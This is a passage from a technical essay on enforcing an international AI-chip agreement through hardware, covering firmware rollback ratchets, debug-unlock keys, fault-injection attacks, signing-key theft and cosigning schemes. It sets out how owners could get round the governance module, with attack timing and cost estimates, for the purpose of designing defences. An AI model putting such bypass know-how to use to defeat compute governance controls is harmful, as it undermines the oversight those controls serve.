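A manual for NVIDIA's network switches describes an external ratchet, in which an external root of trust keeps a minimum security version for each component it protects. Raising that minimum is a separate step from installing an update, so an administrator can run new firmware for months without raising it. Treaty partners would have to make raising the minimum part of the update.

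### Running out of fuses

A manufacturer can store a ratchet as an ordinary binary number if it writes the number only once, in the factory. Seven fuses are enough for any number from 0 to 127. A ratchet that rises later cannot be stored this way, because going from 3 (011 in binary) to 4 (100) would mean resetting two blown fuses, which is impossible.

For updates in the field, NVIDIA therefore burns one more fuse for each step. The main start-up firmware has 32 of these fuses, and each of the three auxiliary processors has 16. The chip adds the number of fuses burned in the field to the number set at the factory, so a chip that left the factory at 5 and has since burned three fuses has a ratchet of 8.

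If an agreement required burning one fuse a month, 16 fuses would last 16 months. At one a quarter, they would last four years. The manufacturer can save fuses by numbering security levels separately from releases. For example, it could publish ten releases at level 8 and move to level 9 only after fixing a flaw that let someone bypass the module.

Once the fuses run out, revoking signing keys offers another way to block older firmware. In one example in the switch manual, a component has 64 numbered keys, of which 57 are revoked and seven are still allowed. That would permit at most six more revocations, because one key has to remain for the firmware in use.

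### A way back from a bad update

Manufacturers have good reasons to let customers undo a firmware update. NVIDIA warns in the compatibility matrix for Secure AI, its confidential-computing product, that firmware 1.6.0 for HGX Hopper systems might make a GPU lose its connection to the host computer during boot in one protected mode, and it recommends 1.7.0 for that mode. An operator that had installed a faulty release on thousands of GPUs would want to return quickly to one that worked.

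NVIDIA's *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade*, part of its guide to a server with eight H100s, describes how administrators can override the update tool's version check. This need not defeat a ratchet, which determines whether the chip will run the firmware that the tool has written to flash. If the ratchet is at 8, forcing version 7 into flash leaves the accelerator unable to start.

NVIDIA's vehicle chips show how much a manufacturer may do to preserve a way back to older firmware. The chip stores two copies of its start-up firmware and raises the ratchet only to the lower of the two versions, so the spare copy still works. The ratchet does not rise in the field unless the customer opts in by burning a fuse. If the voltage or temperature is unsuitable for burning fuses, the chip continues booting and tries again at the next boot.

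These choices make sense for a car, but under an agreement each would let an owner keep the ratchet from advancing. Version 8 would instead have to block useful work until both copies were up to date and the ratchet had reached 8. The manufacturer could still provide a fallback by releasing a second, more cautious build at the same security level. If both builds required the module, the owner could switch between them but could not return to version 7.

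Raising the ratchet above every existing release would also be dangerous, because the chip would have no firmware left to run. NVIDIA's vehicle chips can lock their fuses at the end of the ratchet step to prevent "malicious over-ratcheting". An owner under an agreement would worry that a foreign partner could use the module to sabotage chips this way. In the signer protocol, the module sends a minimum version with each ticket. The boot ROM should raise the ratchet only after confirming that the image about to run meets that minimum and has the manufacturer's signature. A hostile module could then still keep the chip from starting, but it could not permanently block the firmware the chip already has.

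NVIDIA limits firmware downgrades in some products. Besides the limit at firmware 1.8.0 for Secure AI on Hopper systems, NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* set one at release 40.45.1020 for a network card. NVIDIA calls both downgrades "not supported", which may mean that the chip rejects the older file, or only that NVIDIA will not help with any problems that result. An owner determined to downgrade would be stopped only if the chip rejects the file.

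Recent flaws in the management controller of a Supermicro server board, a small computer that looks after the server, show why this matters. *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, an advisory from the security company Binarly, describes a flaw reported in May 2025 that let Binarly run altered software on the controller despite its root of trust. The latest firmware also accepted an older release, and a version that Supermicro published after the report was still vulnerable. In October 2025, Binarly reported another bypass, described in a second advisory with the same title, and again found that the latest firmware could be downgraded.

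According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-12007* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, Supermicro fixed this second bypass in version 01.06.10 after version 01.05.02 was found vulnerable. The entry lists no known attacks. The fix fully protects a server only if the server cannot return to 01.05.02, so the server needs a ratchet as well as a repaired signature check.

### Confirming the ratchet across a fleet

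An inspector cannot read a chip's fuses by looking at it or determine its ratchet value from the version of the running firmware, so the chip has to report the value in a signed statement. Because the ratchet never falls, a truthful report that it has reached 8 stays true for the life of the chip, whereas a report of the running firmware may be out of date after the next restart.

1. The manufacturer gives the inspectors the identity number and public key of every accelerator it has delivered.
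2. The inspectors send each accelerator a fresh nonce.
3. The accelerator returns a signed report containing the nonce, its identity number, the value of each ratchet and a digest of its running firmware.
4. The inspectors verify the signature and the nonce, then compare each ratchet with the minimum that the agreement requires.
5. The owner accounts for every accelerator that has not sent a satisfactory report, by presenting it for an update or proving its destruction.

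NVIDIA already reports similar facts about other components. Its *eRoT Measurements* lists 64 measurements from the external root of trust in a switch tray. They include digests of the anti-rollback fuses for that chip and for the component it protects, and the security versions of the firmware in the active and spare slots. NVIDIA publishes reference values for comparison. The components listed for the tray do not include a GPU, so an accelerator would need an equivalent report covering its own die.

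A digest of the fuses does not reveal the ratchet directly, but a field of 32 fuses that burn one at a time has only 33 possible states. An inspector who knew the exact format could compute all 33 digests and see which one matched. The inspector would also need to check the spare slot, which can differ from the active slot for a few minutes after an update while the chip copies the new firmware across. If the difference lasts, the owner may be keeping an old release in reserve.

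Flawed firmware could produce a false report. For example, an accelerator running version 9 might report a ratchet value of 10 when the true value was 8. The H100's signing key depends on the firmware it has loaded, so inspectors could recognise a report signed under version 9 and reject it, whatever value it gave.

The reports would normally travel over the owner's network, so an accelerator in another building could send the report for one in the rack. Inspectors could guard against this by picking accelerators at random and connecting their own equipment to them. If one accelerator in a hundred had a low ratchet, a random sample of 300 would include at least one such accelerator about 95 per cent of the time. But inspectors can sample only the accelerators they have been shown, so they would have to rely on the manufacturer's delivery records to find a hidden stockpile.

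## Can debug access or physical tampering get around the check?

A ratchet blocks old firmware, but an owner may not need to load approved firmware. Manufacturers build test and repair functions into their chips, and some of these can control a processor before any signature check. An owner with the right equipment can also physically disturb the chip so that the check produces the wrong result.

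### Why chips have test ports

A manufacturer has to test each new chip before selling it. The test equipment connects to a test port, a few pins that give access to the chip's internal circuits. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how a factory tester uses this port to burn fuses and run tests as it prepares a blank chip for sale.

An owner with the same access could simply skip the ticket check. Security chips therefore record a life-cycle state in fuses, and this state determines which test and debug functions work. Caliptra, the open design for a root of trust inside the die, takes its states largely from OpenTitan. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) includes these:

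| State | Purpose | Test and debug functions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Blank chip | Closed until the tester supplies a token |
| Test unlocked | Factory testing | Open |
| Manufacturing | Loading the chip's secrets | Debug open, low-level circuit tests closed |
| Production | Normal use | Closed, but a signed request can reopen some |
| Production end | Normal use, with no route to the repair state | As in production |
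| Repair | Fault-finding on a returned chip | Open |
| Scrap | End of life | Closed, and the chip no longer works |

Because fuses cannot be reset, a chip can never return to an earlier state, such as from production to manufacturing. A chip in production can still enter the repair state if someone supplies a secret token and sets a particular pin. The parties to an agreement would therefore prefer "production end", although the manufacturer would then find it harder to diagnose chips that customers return. If the fuses match no state, the chip does nothing, so an owner gains nothing by damaging fuses at random.

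Some manufacturers allow a chip to be returned to an earlier lifecycle state. Renesas' *Device Lifecycle Management for Cortex-M33* (2024) advertises this feature, which requires authorisation. It helps product developers, but the parties to an agreement would have one more key to worry about.

The fuses protect only chips that have reached the production state. A manufacturer may give its engineers early samples with the test functions still open, and a thief could divert chips before the factory finishes them. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes locked test states for chips in transit, in which the chip does nothing until it receives a token. However, the token that first wakes a blank chip is the same for every chip of the design, so if it leaked, every chip still blank would be affected. Caliptra keeps the life-cycle controller's test port accessible in every state, so inspectors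 could find unfinished chips by reading the state directly.

### The unlock key

Engineers sometimes need to examine a chip that has failed in a customer's server, so many designs include an authorised debug unlock that reopens some of the closed functions for whoever holds the right key. Caliptra has one in its production state.

1. Someone sets a pin on the board before the chip leaves reset, to signal a debug request.
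2. The hardware erases the chip's unique secret and other secret values.
3. The person requests a level of access. By default there are eight.
4. The boot ROM replies with the chip's identity number and a fresh random number.
5. The key holder signs this challenge twice, once with a conventional algorithm and once with an algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers. The reply includes both public keys.
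6. The boot ROM compares the digest of those keys with the digest that the fuses hold for the requested level. If they match and both signatures are valid, the chip opens that level.

Like a boot ticket, the reply to an unlock request works for only one chip and one challenge. But an unlock can give its holder control of the processors that check tickets, while a ticket only lets the chip run one approved image. The unlock key is therefore a second master key. A manufacturer that holds it could, by choice or on a government's order, free any chip from the module's control without signing new firmware.

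The pin in step 1 stops remote attackers because they cannot touch the board, but it does not stop the owner. The chip maker also decides what access most of the eight levels give, so the parties would have to examine each one.

The parties could ask the manufacturer to leave the unlock function permanently disabled. If the manufacturer needs it for repairs, it could hold one of the two private signing keys and the parties the other, so that neither could unlock a chip alone. This would probably need no new circuitry, because the boot ROM already requires both signatures. But each side's veto would then depend on a single algorithm, and the designers included two in case one failed.

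A fresh challenge matters as much for debug unlocking as it does for tickets. According to Silicon Labs' *Debug Unlock*, one unlock token for the company's chips works after every reset until someone changes the chip's challenge value. The company expects a contractor to return the device after debugging so that the device's maker can change the value. An owner who wanted to escape an agreement would keep the device and the token, and the token would continue to work.

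#### What erasing the secrets achieves

Step 2 protects the decryptor, the arrangement in which the module sends the chip a wrapped key. A chip without its unique secret cannot unwrap that key, so opening debug does not give the owner usable firmware. CHIPS Alliance describes the erasure as irreversible in one place and temporary in another. The hardware may clear only its working copies of the secret and reload them from the fuses at the next normal start. If so, a chip could leave debug mode and return to service.

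Erasure does not protect the signer arrangement, because the chip there holds only public information. An owner who had opened debug access could start the chip from unencrypted firmware without a ticket. To prevent this, the designers could keep the chip's arithmetic units switched off whenever debug access is open. Repair staff would then be unable to test those units through debug access, so the manufacturer might have to diagnose faults in them at a site that the parties supervise.

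### Evidence that someone opened a chip

If the unlock function has to stay, the parties will want to know when anyone uses it. NVIDIA's external root of trust, a separate chip that checks firmware on many of its boards, already reports this. One of its 64 attestation measurements shows whether a debug token is installed and how many times one has been installed. NVIDIA publishes a reference value for this measurement, so a customer's software can flag a device with a different history. Another measurement lists a serial number, a nonce and a firmware version for the token, which suggests that each token works on only one device.

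The count is useful because an owner could unlock a chip's debug access, alter something and lock it again between two inspections. If the count had risen from 0 to 1 since the last visit, inspectors would ask who had requested the token and why. The count must be stored where debug access cannot change it, or the same token would let its user erase the evidence.

These measurements, like the fuse measurements described earlier, do not cover GPUs. A GPU's debug port would need a count kept inside the GPU, because a count kept on the board stays behind when someone moves the GPU to another board.

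The H100 also has a milder debug setting, "DevTools" mode, that customers can use themselves. NVIDIA says that in this mode the GPU follows the steps of confidential computing with the security protections disabled, so that developers can measure performance. There is no sign that this mode affects the firmware check, but treaty partners who relied on confidential computing would have to confirm that all its protections were on.

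### Flaws in the permanent code

Attackers can also target recovery modes. Manufacturers often build a recovery mode into the boot ROM so that the chip can receive a working copy of its firmware if the one in flash becomes corrupted. The recovery code runs very early and accepts data from outside, so a mistake in it can be serious.

The NVIDIA Tegra processor in the Nintendo Switch games console had such a mistake. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reports that the security researcher Kate Temkin found a coding error in how the boot ROM's recovery mode handled USB data. Someone with physical access could run their own code before the chip applied any restrictions, and could read secrets in the fuses. NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, says that the error affected some Tegra processors released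 before 2016.

NVIDIA could make small corrections to the boot ROM in the factory but not afterwards, so every affected chip already sold kept the flaw. Temkin had warned NVIDIA and planned to publish the details in June 2018, but did so in April after another group disclosed the flaw. A government that found a similar flaw in an accelerator would have no reason to warn anyone.

NVIDIA said the flaw did not affect its GPUs or the newer Tegra X2, according to Threatpost. The case is still relevant to accelerators, because a boot ROM with a ticket check could also contain recovery code with a similar error. The parties would want to review all of that code before the factory made the first chip.

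#### Functions that nobody documented

Undocumented test functions can also remain in a chip. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), of the security company Kaspersky, investigated an attack on their colleagues' iPhones. In its last hardware step, the attack bypassed the hardware protection on the most sensitive part of the phone's memory by writing to publicly undocumented registers that Apple's firmware never accessed. Five generations of Apple's phone chips, the A12 to the A16, had this feature.

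Larin and colleagues guessed that Apple's engineers or the factory had used the registers for debugging or testing, or that Apple had included them by mistake. Each write to the registers required a check value, which the researchers first took for a secret hash. In January 2024 they reported that another researcher had recognised it as an error-correcting code, which suggested that the registers gave direct access to the chip's cache (its fast internal memory). They could not explain how the attackers had learned to use the registers.

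Apple fixed the problem with a software update that blocks access to those registers. The fix works because an attacker has to go through the phone's operating system to reach the hardware, and Apple controls the operating system. On an accelerator, the owner controls the host computer and can replace the driver, so a similar fix would have to be in the accelerator's firmware or hardware. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of the registers that the host can reach on an H100 belongs to a forgotten test function. NVIDIA could check its design files for such functions much faster than an outsider could test the chip.

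### Making a chip skip the check

A processor works reliably only within certain limits of voltage, timing and temperature. A very short disturbance, for example in the power supply, can make it skip an instruction or misread a value. If this happens while the boot ROM is checking a signature, the chip may run firmware that nobody approved. Petrie and Aarne describe this as the most common physical attack on secure boot. Researchers also cause such faults with laser light and electromagnetic pulses.

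As a defence, designers can write the code so that a skipped instruction leads to a refusal, and add random delays so that an attacker cannot predict when the check will happen. Sensors can detect an abnormal voltage and reset the chip. The boot ROM can also check the signature more than once.

Repeating the check can help a lot. For example, a disturbance might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating one check, and the owner might be able to restart the chip once a second.

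- With one check, the owner succeeds after about 17 minutes on average.
- With two independent checks, the chance falls to 1 in a million, and the average rises to between 11 and 12 days.
- With three, the chance is 1 in a billion, and the average is about 32 years.

The benefit depends on the checks being independent. If both read the same stored result, one disturbance to that result could defeat them together.

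#### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One console withstood public attempts to breach it for more than ten years. In 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented what TechSpot calls the first public, reproducible breach of its hardware defences. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, those defences included the lack of a usable debug interface, error correction when fetching instructions, and random delays. Gaasedelen had to find the right moment to attack through searches that took roughly 100,000 to several million restarts. At an assumed one restart a second, 100,000 take about 28 hours. A second console of the same type might need fewer restarts, because these were spent finding the right moment.

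*Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that an attack on the Xbox One succeeded with two voltage disturbances in quick succession. It gave complete control of the console, including access to the security processor that decrypts firmware and games. Gaasedelen says nobody can patch it because the weakness is in the silicon. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* adds that the attack works only on the original version of the console and is impractical for widespread use.

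#### The RP2350

In the other recent case, Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, offered prizes to anyone who could extract a secret from its RP2350 microcontroller. The chip has secure boot, voltage-disturbance detectors and a second processor that cross-checks the first. heise online's *Raspberry Pi RP2350* reports that four winners received $20,000 each in 2025, and that another attack beat the disturbance detector. *Security through Transparency*, by Muench, Cullen and colleagues, describes the attacks that succeeded, all despite the chip's dedicated defences.

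Physical tampering reopened debug access on Raspberry Pi's RP2350 chip. Tom's Hardware's *Raspberry Pi's RP2350 Hacking Challenge results announced* explains that Aedan Cullen switched on processor cores that the fuses had "permanently disabled", along with their debug port. The fuses had not changed, but a disturbance to the power supply corrupted the copy of their settings that the chip makes at power-on. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* confirms that debug access opened regardless of the fuse settings, and that the company had no fix at the time.

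A life-cycle state therefore protects a chip only if the chip reads it correctly. A safer design treats any doubtful reading as "closed". Caliptra follows this principle by disabling the chip when the state is unrecognised. Its hardware also rechecks the working copy of the fuses against a stored digest at irregular intervals. Only tests on finished chips can show whether these measures would withstand a determined laboratory.

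Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* describes a new version of the chip that corrects the fault. One problem remained, because a prize-winner had used slow, expensive laboratory work to read out the contents of the fuse array in pairs of bits. The method shows whether at least one bit in each pair is 1, but not which. A designer can defend against it by storing every secret bit next to its opposite, so that each pair contains exactly one 1 and all pairs look the same. For an agreement, this type of attack threatens only the decryptor.

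#### What the cases imply for accelerators

These attacks vary widely in difficulty. Raspberry Pi's *30000 badges and still no hack* quotes Thomas Roth, a hardware security researcher, as saying that fault injection has moved from professional laboratories to "essentially anyone with some basic skill". Reading fuses directly still takes specialised equipment and a lot of time.

Attacking a data-centre GPU could take much more or less time than attacking a console chip or a small microcontroller. NVIDIA says that it added countermeasures against fault injection in the Turing and Ampere generations, but the RP2350 also had such countermeasures. NVIDIA leaves the H100's main memory unencrypted and considers it safe from "everyday physical attack tools", which suggests that it had in mind an attacker with less capable tools than a state laboratory has.

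### Attacks on one chip and attacks on all of them

How much a weakness damages an agreement depends mainly on what the owner has to repeat for each accelerator.

| Weakness | Work for each further chip | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked or misused unlock key | One signed reply | Divided control of the key, or no unlock function |
| Boot ROM error, as in Tegra | A brief physical connection | New silicon |
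| Undocumented registers, as in Apple's chips | Running software | A block that the owner cannot remove |
| Fault injection, as on the Xbox One and RP2350 | Bench work and repeated restarts | Better defences in new silicon, and inspection |
| Reading secrets from fuses | Slow laboratory work | Storage that hides the values, and a different secret in every chip |

The first three weaknesses let an owner open a whole fleet with little more effort than opening one chip. The last two can too, if the first chip contains a secret shared by all chips of its type. Otherwise, the owner has to work on each accelerator separately.

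The owner may also have to repeat a disturbance every time the chip starts. This would be a heavy burden for a data centre that restarts its accelerators daily, but a much lighter one if they run for months between restarts.

### Seals, sensors and self-destruction

Enclosures are meant to make physical tampering with each chip slower or more visible. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows that someone has opened it, enough to deter a state that cheats covertly. Against a state that breaks the agreement openly, they think it is necessary to use a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the accelerator when someone breaks in.

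The forum post *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* argues that destroying the chip is much easier than deciding when to do it. If a sensor treats heat as a sign of attack, an air-conditioning failure could destroy a data centre's accelerators. If the sensor tolerates heat, attackers have more room to experiment. Someone could also trigger false alarms on purpose until the owner demanded that the system be removed. With a yearly false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, a fleet of 50,000 would lose about 50 working accelerators a year.

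Repairs raise a similar problem. If nobody may open the enclosure, a minor fault inside it can mean throwing away an expensive accelerator. A key lets technicians in, but a fault in the lock or its power supply can still keep them out.

The post suggests relying more on detecting a breach than on preventing it. The accelerators would be in a data centre that several parties monitor, with cameras and surprise inspections of the boxes. The seals would then only have to slow an intruder down. This makes the engineering easier, but the parties have to agree in advance on what happens after a breach, and the cameras can be hacked.

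A commenter on the post proposes a different defence, similar to the embedded off-switches mentioned earlier. The manufacturer would place dozens to thousands of small locks throughout the chip's circuits, each needing its own authorisation. To unlock a single accelerator, an owner would have to alter the silicon in many places at nanometre scale. If this worked as intended, unlocking a chip might go from taking hours to being closer in difficulty to making one. The defence would need a new chip design and could not help with accelerators already sold.

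### Fifty working years

Suppose an agreement covers 50,000 accelerators, and bypassing the module on one takes a skilled technician two hours. Bypassing all of them would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years for one technician working 2,000 hours a year.

Whether inspectors would notice depends on how quickly the owner needs the chips. A covert team of 50 technicians could alter 200 accelerators a day and finish the fleet in about a year. After one month, it would have altered about 4,200, or 8.4 per cent of the fleet. If inspectors then opened 50 accelerators at random, they would have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. This assumes that the work leaves marks inspectors can recognise and that the owner cannot swap chips before the inspection.

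A smaller operation is harder to catch. If the owner altered only 1,000 accelerators, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 64 per cent of the time. Three monthly samples would raise the chance to about 95 per cent. Inspectors therefore have to return regularly, and the agreement has to treat even one altered accelerator as a serious matter.

The two hours per chip may also be mostly machine time, because much of fault injection consists of automatic restarts that a bench can run unattended. If a technician needed only 12 minutes to set up each chip, the labour would fall from 50 working years to five. With 500 benches running day and night, the whole fleet would take a little over eight days.

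A state could afford this labour. At an assumed $100 an hour, 100,000 hours would cost $10 million, while 50,000 accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each cost $1.5 billion. A government that had decided to break the agreement openly could assign 1,000 technicians, who would finish in two and a half working weeks even without automation. Inspectors would see the work or notice that the owner had locked them out, but seals and sampling could not stop it. Designers can lengthen the delay by making each chip harder to alter. At 20 hours a chip, the same technicians would need about 25 weeks, giving the other parties several months to respond.

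## Who can sign firmware that ignores the module?

If someone signs firmware that starts the chip without the module, the owner needs neither technicians nor laboratory equipment to bypass it. Data centres install firmware by script. If a script updated 500 accelerators at a time and each batch took ten minutes, it would reach all 50,000 in about 17 hours, compared with 50 working years for one technician altering them by hand.

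### Why the vendor key outranks the module

On a chip that trusts only its manufacturer, the boot ROM checks whether the vendor key signed the image and whether the version is at least as high as the ratchet. Suppose the ratchet is at 15 and version 15 requires the module. If an engineer removes that requirement, numbers the new image 16 and signs it with the vendor key, the image passes both checks. The module takes no part in these checks, so this works no matter how well the module protects its own keys.

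Signed firmware that ignores the module will start every accelerator of the type it was written for, unless the signer ties it to one chip's identity number. The manufacturer cannot recall it. Later firmware can raise the ratchet or withdraw the signing key, but only on chips whose owners install that firmware, and an owner whose chips no longer depend on the module has no reason to install it.

There may also be more than one relevant vendor key. Petrie and Aarne point out that several manufacturers make components for each accelerator, and that changing a component's firmware may not require help from the accelerator's main designer. A key for a network controller probably cannot start the GPU beside it. The parties would still need to list every signing key, what it can approve and what the approved code can do, along with the keys that unlock debug access.

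### Theft

Thieves have already taken signing keys from NVIDIA, though not the ones that sign its accelerator firmware. In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ copied a large amount of the company's internal data. The files it published included two certificates that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software. Both had expired, but Windows makes exceptions for some old drivers, and other criminals soon used the certificates to disguise malware as NVIDIA software.

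The certificates did not unlock any GPU, because Windows uses them to check drivers, while the GPU checks its firmware against a different key. There is no public evidence that the group obtained that key. However, one of its demands was that NVIDIA remove the limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards.

The theft from the computer maker MSI in 2023 was more serious. A ransomware group published MSI's internal files, and Binarly found that they contained firmware-signing keys for dozens of products and Boot Guard keys for more than a hundred. Boot Guard is Intel's counterpart to AMD's Platform Secure Boot. It stores a digest of the computer maker's key in fuses, so MSI could not replace the key on machines it had already sold. Anyone with a copy of the key could sign start-up firmware that those machines would accept. Intel said that computer makers generate these keys themselves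 and that the leak did not include Intel's own signing keys.

The parties to an agreement would face the same problem if they burned the digest of an everyday signing key into each accelerator and then lost the key. They could avoid this by instead burning in the digest of a joint key that stays offline and certifies other keys, as described for the signer.

Manufacturers can keep a private key in a hardware device that signs files but never reveals the key. An intruder then can't copy the key, but one who controls the computers that prepare firmware can still submit a malicious file and receive a genuine signature. Rohlf (2024), who is sceptical of governing AI through chips, expects capable states to target the source code and the devices of the engineers who write it. He also argues that the iPhone's strong security record is a poor guide to how well an export-control mechanism would hold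 up, because an adversary would invest far more in defeating one than anyone invests in unlocking phones.

### Mistakes

A manufacturer can also release the wrong file. In February 2021, NVIDIA released the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card designed to slow down when it detected Ethereum mining. The company said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. In March, it published a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. NVIDIA said the driver had accidentally included code meant for internal development.

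No key leaked, and nobody broke the signature check. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people who had downloaded it kept their copies. Cards shipped from mid-May needed a newer driver with an updated limit, but this change didn't affect cards already in use.

Petrie thinks a licence check would probably be simpler to write than the mining limit, because the chip would not have to detect what kind of work it was doing. A simpler check might contain fewer errors, but the same accident could still happen. NVIDIA's engineers would presumably need internal builds that run without a module, if only to test chips before modules exist. Posting one such build, signed with the production key, to a download page would be enough to repeat the accident.

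The check inside the chip can also be flawed. In 2025, Google's security researchers showed that several generations of AMD processors would accept microcode that AMD had never signed. The processors checked the public key in each update by comparing its digest with a stored digest of AMD's key. But AMD computed the digests with a function that is safe only while the key it uses stays secret, and every affected processor used the same secret key, which AMD took from a published example. The researchers could therefore make a different public key with the same digest as AMD's.

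Researchers demonstrated a flaw in AMD processors by using altered microcode to make the random-number instruction return 4 every time. A chip that drew its nonces this way would use the same one at every start and accept a recorded ticket. Exploiting the flaw required full administrator control of the computer, and the altered microcode disappeared when the power went off. The flaw was in general-purpose processors, not accelerators, and AMD issued a fix. AMD's private key stayed secret throughout, so the parties cannot judge a scheme only by how well the manufacturer guards its key.

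| Case | What got out or went wrong | What it unlocked | What it did not unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060, 2021 | NVIDIA released a driver with internal code | The mining limit, in some configurations | The card's check on firmware signatures |
| NVIDIA theft, 2022 | Two expired certificates for Windows software | Windows' check on some drivers | The GPU's check on firmware |
| MSI theft, 2023 | Firmware and Boot Guard keys | Start-up firmware on many MSI products | Intel's own signing keys |
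| AMD microcode, 2025 | A weak digest function in the processor | Microcode on several processor generations, until power-off | AMD's private key |

### An insider

Petrie raises the risk that an accelerator maker's employee could secretly alter firmware. There seems to be no public case of this, and the closest well-documented parallel comes from open-source software.

In March 2024, the engineer Andres Freund traced a login delay of about half a second to a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool installed on many Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had worked on the project for more than two years, earned the right to publish releases, and put the back door into two of them. Those releases had reached mainly test versions of Linux when Freund discovered the back door.

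Part of the malicious code was only in the release files, so even a careful reader of the public source code would have missed it. The contributor had every permission needed to publish the releases. An equally patient firmware engineer would have an easier time in one respect, because few outsiders can read an accelerator's firmware or measure how it normally behaves.

### An order from the manufacturer's government

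The best evidence for this route is a case from February 2016, when an American court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting, and Apple refused. Apple would have had to write and sign software that removed the limits on guessing the passcode. The FBI could have written such software itself, but the phone would have run it only with Apple's signature.

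Apple challenged the order, and the government dropped it in March after someone else found a way into the phone. No court made a final ruling on whether the government could compel the signature. The order allowed Apple to tie the software to that one phone, which would have made it much like a boot ticket. A government that wanted to escape a treaty would ask for an image without that restriction.

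Apple also fought in public and had customers to reassure. A manufacturer that agreed with its government about a treaty, or that supplied its armed forces, might not object, and the other side might never learn of the request. The same concern applies in China, whose 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. American negotiators would have to consider how Huawei would respond to a government request to sign an Ascend image that ignored the module.

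### Requiring a second signature

If the die checks a second key, the manufacturer can no longer free the chip alone. An image *m* starts only if both of these give "valid":

Verify(vendor public key, H(*m*), *s*₁)

Verify(parties' public key, H(*m*), *s*₂).

Some chips on sale already support this arrangement, called cosigning. A thief with the vendor key, a bribed engineer and a government that can give orders only to the manufacturer would all lack *s*₂. Cosigning would also block a mistaken release, unless the parties signed it without noticing the mistake.

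The requirement for a partner's signature has to be built into the die. NVIDIA could promise never to release H100 firmware without a partner's approval, and could publish both signatures with each file. But as long as the chip checks only NVIDIA's signature, that promise is a company procedure that an insider or a government can override.

Cosigning also gives each signer a veto over repairs. Suppose someone discovers a flaw that lets intruders read a customer's model weights, and NVIDIA has a fix within a week. If the parties' experts take two months to review the fix, every accelerator stays exposed during the review. A government among the signers could delay on purpose, because the proposed fix would show its intelligence service where the flaw is and the delay would give it time to exploit it. The manufacturer could also hold up a change that made the module check stricter. Accelerators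 already in use would keep working during a veto, since they can keep running the last approved version.

### Two of three

Threshold signing reduces the veto problem. The parties name *n* signers and accept any image that at least *k* of them approve. Approving an image then takes *k* signers, and blocking one takes *n* − *k* + 1. With two of three, any two signers can approve or block an image, and no signer can do either alone.

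One method uses a straight line to split the private key into shares. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives the three signers its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. The first and third signers can work out that the slope is (16 − 10) ÷ 2 = 3, so the line crosses the axis at 10 − 3 = 7. The first signer alone knows only one point, and a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. Real schemes use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides the slope, and the signers never reassemble the key. Each signer uses a share to compute part of a signature, and any two parts combine into an ordinary signature.

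Because the three parties jointly produce an ordinary signature, the boot ROM needs only one public key to check it. Several governments could therefore share a chip's single spare key slot without any change to the boot ROM.

To compare arrangements, we assume that each signer has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of its key during the agreement and a 10 per cent chance of being slow or unwilling when an urgent fix arrives, and that these events are independent.

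| Signatures needed | Chance that compromised keys can approve a rogue image | Chance that an urgent fix is held up |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 2% | 10% |
| Two of two | 0.04% | 19% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| Three of three | 0.0008% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of three signers does far better than a single signer in both columns. The advantage depends on the signers being independent, which is hard to achieve between governments. If the three signers were NVIDIA, an American agency and a Chinese agency, the US government could obtain two signatures with one order, which would give it full control of an arrangement that looks balanced.

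The signers could instead be an American agency, a Chinese agency and a technical body that both governments appoint. Either government would then need the technical body's help to free its chips from the module without the other's approval. Each would worry that the other had won over the body's staff, and an intelligence service would know whom to approach. Firmware approved by both governments would be no threat, since they are the parties to the agreement.

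The same arithmetic applies to Petrie's two-thirds rule for licences. With nine regulators, six would have to sign and four could block. The rule covers licences, not firmware, so it does not restrict which firmware the manufacturer can sign. Petrie also thinks a chip manufacturer should probably not decide on licences, because it might avoid refusing them for fear of bad publicity.

### Different rules for different updates

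For the separate processor that would check an accelerator's work, Petrie and Aarne propose that updates take effect if and only if enough pre-specified stakeholders authorise them. Different kinds of update could need different approvers.

An accelerator could use this flexibility to apply different signing rules to urgent repairs and to changes in the module requirement. The boot ROM cannot tell the two kinds of update apart, because both are signed files, so the designers would have to put the module check in a small file of its own. That file would run first and start nothing else until it received a valid ticket. Changing it would require signatures from the manufacturer and both governments. The rest of the firmware, which is larger and needs more frequent repair, could follow the two-of-three rule.

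On an H100, the strict rule would most naturally apply to the FSP's firmware, and GSP-RM could follow the looser one. The separation would fail if a file under the looser rule could start the chip without the FSP. Any limit on the chip's use that GSP-RM enforced would also be protected only by the looser rule.

Petrie and Aarne add that an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. This would help if a signer ceased to exist or a new country joined. But if two of three signers could change the list of signers, they could remove the third and then approve whatever they liked. Changes to the list should therefore need every signer, or at least both governments. But a government leaving the agreement could then prevent the others from replacing it.

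#### Could the parties share the vendor key?

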